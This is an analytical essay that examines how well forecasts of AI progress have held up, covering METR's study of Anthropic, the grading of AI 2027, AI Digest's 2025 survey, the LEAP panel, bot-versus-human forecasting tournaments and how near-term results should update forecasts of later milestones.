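Zvi argues that many of these revisions were months overdue. In his view, forecasters should have expected an investigation inside Anthropic to find that research was accelerating, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying so for some time. He changed his own estimates only slightly and considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. He adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, in a model's safety documentation, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

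Under the rule about predictable movement, if forecasters thought METR would probably confirm the companies' claims, they should have made most of their revision before it did. But companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate, so it was reasonable to discount their claims until someone outside checked them. Zvi also reports that METR's team, who were best placed to guess the result, had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, a large revision by others is easier to defend.

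Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, similarly found that most groups of forecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. If forecasters consistently underestimate progress, their revisions would be predictable. But forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together, so the underestimates from those 18 months are closer to one piece of evidence for a lasting bias than to dozens.

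Outsiders can check little of the evidence on whether the revisions were too large. Anthropic removed the most important data from the public version of the study because it considered them commercially sensitive. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic found that too much was missing. Critics also object that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to determine by how much.

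Data from other companies suggest slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that AI used internally at OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. METR's index consists mostly of well-specified tests, so its trend and Naam's findings could both be true. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, and the companies may also really differ. Real tasks should carry a good deal of weight in forecasts of automated research, so the November dates look somewhat too confident.

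### Forecasters outside the AI 2027 team

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave much later dates before the METR study. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so their median without that assumption would be later.

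LEAP's demanding definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But TED-AI is at least as demanding, and in April Kokotajlo's median for it was around mid-2029. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will progress, since different definitions can't explain a gap of two decades.

In November, Cotra found the evidence alarming but thin. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some of it "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also thinks the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence of higher quality.

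Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November. Inc. Russia links the change to a series of scientific results that researchers obtained with AI that month. They include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude. The proof passed its main technical checks by 27 November, but the institute that offers a prize for solving the problem has not officially accepted it. A 15-point revision is large for someone who started at even odds, but far smaller than the change implied by moving a median from 2030 to 2027.

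## How accurate the near-term forecasts have been

Most of the AI forecasts that have come due were about 2025. Around the start of that year, AI Digest surveyed people on how far AI would advance by year's end, and the AI 2027 authors have graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025. Some forecasts for the end of 2026 can also be compared with events so far.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

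Epoch AI counts 421 respondents, while other counts give 413. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Most respondents (73%) claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. A few had serious forecasting credentials, including Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, and Peter Wildeford, who finished 14th.

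In the table, the forecast for each OpenAI risk rating is the probability that the company would raise it by one level.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after OpenAI's o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
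| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% | Raised |
| Its biological, chemical and nuclear risk rating | Medium | 30% | Raised |
| Its model autonomy risk rating | Low | 65% | Raised |
| Its persuasion risk rating | Medium | 40% | Annulled |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
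| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the RE-Bench and FrontierMath benchmarks were almost exactly right, but the FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the errors partly cancelled out in the combined median. The later forecasters also started from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the outcome was based on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

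The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was worse than it looks, because respondents expected a gain of 16 points over o3's 71.7% and the actual gain was nine. Some had argued that AI companies work hard to raise this score and that benchmark scores approach their maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since it estimated the error rate at 5% to 10% and the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's audit later found faults in problems amounting to about 16% of the set, which makes it more plausible that such faults lowered scores.

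Respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Judging by their written reasons, many expected the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores so as not to draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks.

The OSWorld forecast first looked close, with a reported outcome of 66.3%. After Epoch AI published its analysis, that figure was corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the error to almost 13 points. The test had also changed, because its maintainers rewrote most tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The starting score and the outcome therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

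Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores that the survey listed for the seven problems. They probably did not notice this limit, but a few such answers hardly affect a median.

Three of the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings have resolved, and OpenAI raised the rating each time. The median forecasts on these questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. But three decisions by one company aren't enough to show that the forecasters lacked skill.

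The respondents' main error concerned biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Under OpenAI's rules, a model could get the higher rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving people with basic training much better help with a known one. Many respondents argued that models couldn't help develop new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models would be much help to people with little training, and that kind of help was enough for the higher rating.

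Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the question, whose starting value of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting value. It actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

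Respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year. Lifland doubts that this mattered much, because the starting value was annualized, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate got an annualized answer. Cotra's account on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, supports him. She had forecast $17 billion and at first blamed her misreading of the question, since total revenue for 2025 was close to that. She then realized that she must have multiplied the starting value, so the misreading would have made no difference.

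Cotra was also too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She notes that this is the reverse of the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical usefulness.

The forecast for public concern was more than three times too high. Epoch AI suspects that most respondents simply chose a small round number. The few who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to attract far more attention.

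More than a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome four times out of five. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, which is good calibration on average. But the share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue. All the intervals for a question depend on the same outcome, so the average reflects only seven outcomes even though there were 906 intervals.

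Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters predicted benchmark results well and real-world effects less well, partly because they had less data on real-world effects. That is plausible, but the errors on revenue and public concern went in opposite directions, so they don't show that forecasters generally underestimate or overestimate AI's effects.

### The grading of AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each measured quantity they estimated a scenario pace, which is in effect

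pace = (time the scenario took to reach a value) / (time reality took to reach it)

with both times counted from the scenario's start. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six or seven months. Depending on the exact days, that is a pace of roughly 30% to 50%. Lifland gave 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

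The pace differed widely between quantities:

| Quantity | AI 2027's prediction | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| 80% time horizon | Depends on the version of the forecast | Depends on METR's set of tasks | 66% or 104% |
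| AI's speed-up of AI software research | An estimated rise during 2025 | Authors' own estimate | 17% |
| Computing power | Several figures | Mostly estimates | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon has two values because the original graph contained an error. Horizons grew at 66% of the pace predicted by the line on that graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical corrected-model run chosen to match the scenario's dates. The same measurements therefore put AI either well behind schedule or slightly ahead of it.

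The overall figure of 65% also depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected this method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they consider progress in capabilities more informative. Their reason is sound, and the choice does not look self-serving, since it made their scenario appear less accurate.

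The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule. AI agents for everyday tasks appeared but struggled to find users, and coding agents became much more useful. The main exception was the race between American companies. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but the authors estimated the real gap at no more than two months. They also conceded that some correct statements, such as the account of how companies train models to follow written principles, were already true at publication.

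In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. Progress was probably one reason, since revenue and company valuations had risen quickly. But the authors had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 computing predictions. The estimates cover different sets of predictions, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up.

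The biggest error found in the August grading was again an overestimate of public attention to AI. The authors wondered whether they should have used a measure other than the poll, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. But people who work on AI are likely to notice talk about it more than most people do, which is a good reason to trust the poll. The section on mid-2026 also scored poorly, because the Chinese government does not appear to have merged the country's AI projects as it does in the scenario.

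### The dispute over the 17%

The essay on Second Thoughts objected to the 65% average because it included quantities such as datacentre construction. Its author considered AI's speed-up of its own development the scenario's most important prediction and pointed out that this prediction had scored only 17%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% mostly reflected a change in their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. As an invented example, suppose the scenario started with a speed-up of 1.30 and predicted 1.60 a year later. They then decide that the true starting value was 1.05 and that it has since risen to 1.35. The increase of 0.30 matches their prediction, but measured from the original starting value, the speed-up has risen by only 0.05, which is 17% of the predicted increase.

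In this example, reality is ten months behind the scenario and will stay ten months behind if the increase continues at the same rate. It would be a serious mistake to treat 17% as a lasting pace, which would stretch the remaining time almost sixfold. The critic was still right that the lower speed-up matters, because a company takes longer to automate its research if it starts from a lower level. The scenario's authors accept that reality is behind schedule in this respect, and the critic added corrections to the essay.

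Lifland's reply was also confusing. He described progress as "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean 83% of the predicted pace, but that doesn't fit the rest of his explanation.

Unlike revenue, AI's effect on the speed of research was a quantity the authors had to estimate themselves. In August they still scored it far below the other quantities. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, they judged it to be five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large reversal in three months suggests that the earlier scores were very unreliable.

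### How a pace becomes a date

The AI Futures Project turns a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's remaining time:

date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

At 75% of the scenario's pace, real events took 16 months, from the beginning of April 2025 (2025.25) to August 2026, to reach the point the scenario had set for April 2026. The next nine months of the scenario would take 12 months at that pace.

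Applying this to the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the scenario, gives early November 2027. The project nevertheless gives mid-2027 for the automated coder because its calculation uses the beginning of 2027 as the scenario date:

2025.25 + 1.75 / 0.75 = 2027.58

That is about 1 August 2027. The authors don't explain the earlier starting point, but Lifland describes the superhuman coder as the somewhat stronger milestone. A system good enough to replace the company's engineers could plausibly arrive a couple of months before one that also meets the superhuman coder's speed and cost requirements.

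| Pace | Counting to 1 January 2027 | Counting to mid-March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | July 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | June 2027 |

The result varies by about seven months across the project's own range of 70% to 90%, compared with two to four months depending on which scenario date is used.

The formula also assumes a constant pace. When the authors allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, their February dates for the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence moved to mid-2028–mid-2030. All the predictions they had graded were about 2025, before the scenario's AI systems dramatically speed up research.

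### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026 already look too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting value on 20 April was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for a horizon of 8 hours |
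|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two medians, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

The experts' median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 corresponds to one doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had found for 2019 to 2024. At four months per doubling, closer to the recent trend, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by then. The experts' two medians are also hard to reconcile, because going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would take at least two years per doubling, a drastic slowdown. Medians from separate questions don't have to form a consistent path, and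 some panelists may have expected METR to stop measuring. Still, starting from 3 hours 6 minutes, the horizon would reach 8 hours by about March 2027 even at the old rate.

The final result depends on whether the institute accepts METR's November measurements, which use a new set of tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is a 50% horizon, its 80% horizon is probably above all three medians. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, and the same ratio would give Astra an 80% horizon of around four hours.

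*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a forecaster who underestimates test scores could still be right about AI's wider effects, because high scores don't guarantee that companies can put a model to use.

AI Digest's 2026 survey has no final results yet because its questions run until 31 December, but early revenue figures can be compared with Cotra's separate forecasts for the year. Her median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion, about 3.6 times their total at the end of 2025, and her 80th percentile was $300 billion. By spring, according to the Second Thoughts discussion, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $60 billion, twice the 2025 total for all three companies.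 Revenue could therefore exceed her median too.

### How much independent evidence there is

The 2025 survey produced ten answers and the February grading covered 15 predictions, but together they amount to far fewer than 25 independent tests. A model that is good at one benchmark tends to be good at the others, so one unexpectedly strong model can make several forecasts too low at once. o3 alone changed the starting point for two questions. The five benchmark results may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent results.

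The two sets of results also overlap on SWE-bench Verified scores, which both groups overestimated, and revenue, which both underestimated. The groups read much of the same research and share many assumptions, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The survey's respondents chose to take part, and most had heard of it through channels that attract people already interested in fast AI progress. Another group might have done better or worse on the same questions, though this doesn't invalidate the respondents' scores. LEAP has a broader panel, but it answered different questions in a different year. A fair comparison would have both groups answer the same questions in the same week.

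Lifland co-wrote AI 2027, graded it and resolved the survey's questions. Epoch AI collaborated with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project on the most detailed analysis of the survey. Most of the outcomes are publicly available numbers, and the authors publish their calculations, so readers can check the arithmetic. Readers will find it harder to correct for the choice of predictions, which changed between February and August. The authors could remove most of the doubt this creates by fixing the list of predictions and the averaging method before the results are known, and by having someone outside the project estimate the quantities that nobody can observe directly.

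### AI forecasters

Human forecasters no longer have a clear lead over AI systems. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on general world events, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People had taken the top two places in the spring Cup. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, Astral Codex Ten reported.

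A Cup has about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the rankings. Midway through the summer, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one strong spring bot had fallen to about 40th place.

Metaculus' tournaments for bots provide a better comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) answers some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus compares the Pros' median forecast with that of the ten best bots. Metaculus chooses those bots by their results on other questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

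| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result on 2 September. Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros may have had a modest lead or the bots a small one.

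*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an even closer result for the summer, although four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Similarly, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

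These results affect who produces a "community" forecast. Metaculus leaves bots out of its community prediction by default, but it can't easily tell when members have copied an answer from an AI system. On real-money exchanges, AI systems already help set prices. The forecasting company FutureSearch uses its AI to bet on Kalshi when the AI disagrees with the market, and its initial $100,000 grew by 6% between June and September.

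AI could also help with questions that attract only one or two people. Astral Codex Ten's author got a forecast from FutureSearch's system in five minutes for $8. But adding bots doesn't necessarily make the combined forecast more accurate. In the summer tournament, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best bots' combined forecast. Many bots also use the same few language models, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

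The tournaments also don't show that bots can forecast distant AI milestones. The spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026, and a typical one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, enforced by checks on datacentres, and they gave it 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and concluded that these systems are probably not good at such questions. He may be right, but he had no track record to check, because AI forecasters have not existed long enough to be scored on questions that take years to resolve.

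## What a near-term result says about later milestones

Nobody can score a forecast for 2030 yet, so people who disagree about later milestones look for evidence in earlier results. An earlier result helps settle their dispute only if the two sides had different expectations for it.

Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to a fast view, on which AI automates AI research within a few years, and 70% to a slow view, on which this takes decades. A model then reaches a benchmark score that supporters of the fast view had thought 70% likely and supporters of the slow view 50% likely. By Bayes' rule, the reader's probability for the fast view becomes

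(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 37.5%

A result that the two sides had expected at 60% and 10% would raise it to 72%.

| Chance of the result on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Fast view if it happens | Fast view if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 37.5% | 20.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

The ratio between the two sides' probabilities determines how much the reader should change their odds. It is 1.4 in the first row and 6 in the second. Five independent results like the first would shift the odds almost as much as one like the second (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4), but benchmark results are seldom independent.

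The most popular forecasting questions may not be the most informative. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find 75 questions whose answers would change their views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers to various questions would change their forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the interview questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the AI questions that attracted the most activity on two forecasting platforms. The panel was small, and its members' estimates of how much they would change their minds may differ from how much they should.

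### Short and long timelines in the 2025 survey

Epoch AI compared respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

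Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence later did just as well on benchmarks as those who expected it sooner, which is a good reason not to treat the benchmark results as support for a particular date. The AI Futures Project notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for the milestone, which "would naively indicate" that the world is on track for 2030. The same reasoning would put the world on track for the later dates too.

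The short-timeline group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the difference was too small for one year's results to separate the groups. People can also agree on the scores and disagree on what they imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued publicly that it is several decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark progress reveals about the distance to AGI. If both expect a model to pass a test next year, its success gives neither a reason to change his AGI forecast.

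The success of AI 2027's early predictions can be weak evidence for its later ones, because someone who disputes the scenario may expect the same early events. One such reader wrote in an online discussion that his expectations diverge significantly from the scenario only at the start of 2027, when Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. For him, even a perfect match through 2026 would have been weak evidence for what follows.

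### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, set out in November 2025 to make this prediction testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* infers from Anthropic's description that powerful AI could do three things:

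- It could run AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people do.
- In most scientific fields, it could do virtually all the research work at any given company that people can do remotely.
- It could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to do perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States at once.

If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will consider the prediction false. He thinks the first test is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

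Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could emerge", so Greenblatt assumed it meant a probability of about 50%. His own probability was 6%. Given these figures, a reader who starts with 30% confidence in Anthropic's view should drop to 19% if powerful AI does not arrive and rise to 78% if it arrives. A failure would change the reader's confidence much less than a success because, on this reading, Anthropic thought failure was about as likely as success. Greenblatt similarly warns against changing one's mind too much over this one miss.

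Some readers doubted that Anthropic held the prediction firmly. One commenter on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* suspected that it was an old company position nobody had withdrawn. If so, a missed prediction would be weak evidence of how well Anthropic's researchers understand AI progress.

### The intermediate results

Waiting until July 2027 is unsatisfactory, so Greenblatt used AI 2027 as a template to work out what should happen earlier if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was as advanced as the scenario had depicted it for June 2025. The scenario reaches something like powerful AI 27 months after that point, in September 2027. Arrival in March 2027 would leave only 17 months from October 2025 for the same progress, so he shortened the scenario's remaining steps to about 60% of their length.

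In the table, a speed-up of 3 means that AI helps as much as if every research engineer worked three times as fast on the company's ordinary engineering tasks.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Tasks that take two weeks |
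| September 2026 | 5 | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Going from one-day to two-week tasks between March and June requires more than three doublings, each in less than a month. Greenblatt expected a doubling every five and a half months. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like March 2026 in the table, with a speed-up of 1.75 and AI completing tasks nearly a day long.

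He considered several arguments for faster progress. AI could accelerate its own development, but he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall progress by only about 70%, because research also depends on experiments and computing power. A breakthrough could push progress above the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large happened about once a decade. The argument he took most seriously was that AI could barely program on its own 18 months earlier, so another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering. This made him less certain, and he gave a 15% chance to a more than tenfold speed-up of engineering by the end of 2026.

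### How 2026 compared

At the beginning of April, Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's best internal model outperformed a company engineer about half the time on five-hour tasks. The path to powerful AI required a speed-up of 1.8 and success on day-long tasks by March. Greenblatt's own doubling time, counted from October, would have predicted tasks of only about three hours. Progress was therefore slower than the path required but faster than he had expected.

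His next estimate was closer to the path. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview later that month, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a speed-up of 1.75 for research engineering. This matched his median forecast for December, eight months later, and was only slightly below the path's March figure. He described the estimate as a low-confidence guess, and he had also made the forecast it matched.

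Another result came early. On the path, AI systems could usually finish huge, easily checked programming projects, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch, by about October or November. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI was already completing some of these projects by March, including a compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. Greenblatt had expected AI to handle easily checked tasks about four times as long as those it could handle on METR's tests. He raised that estimate to about 20 times, and possibly more than 100.

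For the autumn, the best evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which implied that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt has a simple formula for converting between the two kinds of speed-up. If AI makes a company's staff L times as fast, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

because he attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. A factor of 1.7 corresponds to an L of about 3.7, between the path's figures for June and September. But METR also considered a much smaller acceleration plausible, for which AI's share would be a factor of about 1.24. That corresponds to an L of 1.75, close to what Greenblatt had expected for December. The study's range thus includes both the path to powerful AI and the forecast of the man who gave it 6%.

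There is no public evidence that any company has automated virtually all of its research engineering, which the path requires by this month. The path also depends on AI speeding up AI research. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify in Mythos Preview to human research rather than AI assistance. A jump in capability is weaker evidence that the feedback loop has started if people produced it than if AI did.

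Greenblatt wrote in advance that if progress was faster than he expected but slower than the path, he would move his dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later. Most of the evidence suggests that 2026 fits this description. By April, before the Mythos announcement, he had already raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. His and Anthropic's forecasts should therefore be closer than they were, although the July 2027 test is still seven months away.

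### Conditional questions

In a conditional question, forecasters estimate the probability of one event if another happens first. For example, they might estimate the probability that there will be a superhuman coder by the end of 2029 if an AI completes an open-ended, month-long research project by the end of 2027. A companion question covers the case where no AI completes such a project by then.

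Suppose a forecaster thinks the project result is 20% likely and gives the superhuman coder a 60% chance if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The overall probability is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

When 2027 ends, the forecaster should move to 60% or 20%, depending on the result. Someone who considers the project irrelevant could also start at 28% but would stay there whatever happened. An ordinary question about 2029 would record 28% for both people and hide their disagreement. Conditional questions also commit people to a reaction before they know the result, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

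However, the answer doesn't establish cause and effect. The superhuman coder may be more likely after a successful project only because fast AI progress makes both more likely.

Platforms usually annul the question whose condition fails. In the example, the first question has an 80% chance of annulment, so forecasters who work hard on it will probably never receive a score, and traders will probably have tied up their money for nothing. People therefore have the least reason to take part when the condition is unlikely, though unlikely conditions are often the interesting ones. Splitting one question into two also divides the available forecasters, and adding a second condition divides them again.

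Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) turned the Forecasting Research Institute's work into a series of ten questions that runs from August 2024 to July 2100, so few people can expect to live to see their final score.

Surveys avoid annulment because respondents can say how a result would change their minds without waiting for it. The survey in which experts called high RE-Bench scores uninformative asked for such predictions. But nobody can check whether respondents would change their minds as they predict.

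In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI looked for the sources of their dispute. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes the basic method as asking everyone many conditional questions about the same final outcome, then comparing which conditions matter to whom. It also notes that the method is limited because people who disagree often see the world differently. If one person thinks in terms of benchmark trends and another in terms of missing abilities, a condition central to one may seem meaningless to the other.

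### Looking for disagreements that resolve early

Kokotajlo has tried to find such questions by asking his critics. In an online discussion soon after AI 2027 came out, he invited sceptics to write their own scenarios for the next few years, since people would otherwise compare reality only with his. One sceptic predicted no superhuman AI engineers before 2030. Kokotajlo put a 50% chance on superhuman coders by mid-2028, and asked what the two of them disagreed about that would be settled before 2027.

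Kokotajlo and the sceptic soon found a near-term question on which they disagreed. Kokotajlo expected METR's time horizon to grow at least fourfold within a year, and the sceptic expected it to level off. Kokotajlo said his timelines would lengthen significantly if the trend faltered, and the sceptic would become very worried if it continued. The horizon then grew fourfold in six months, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, as Kokotajlo had predicted.

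A second sceptic in the same discussion did not accept the test. He could imagine a model passing METR's eight-hour tasks by early 2027, but he expected its performance on real work to lag further and further behind, and he thought it would not reliably do a day of an engineer's work. The evidence on this prediction is mixed. In spring 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the tasks AI could handle inside companies were two or three times shorter than those on METR's tests, and he saw no sign of that gap growing quickly. Naam's later figures from OpenAI support the sceptic. They show that the length of tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly for real work than for benchmarks.

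Others publish lists of dated probabilities for anyone to dispute. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, adapted many of theirs from Manifold:

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified | End of August 2026 | 85% |
| AI clearly better than most trained people at geopolitical forecasting | End of November 2026 | 60% |
| Half of all eight-hour software tasks completed | End of March 2027 | 90% |
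| An AI that joins a company like a remote employee and works alone for weeks | End of 2027 | 65% |
| AI better than most mathematicians in every area of mathematical research | End of 2028 | 40% |

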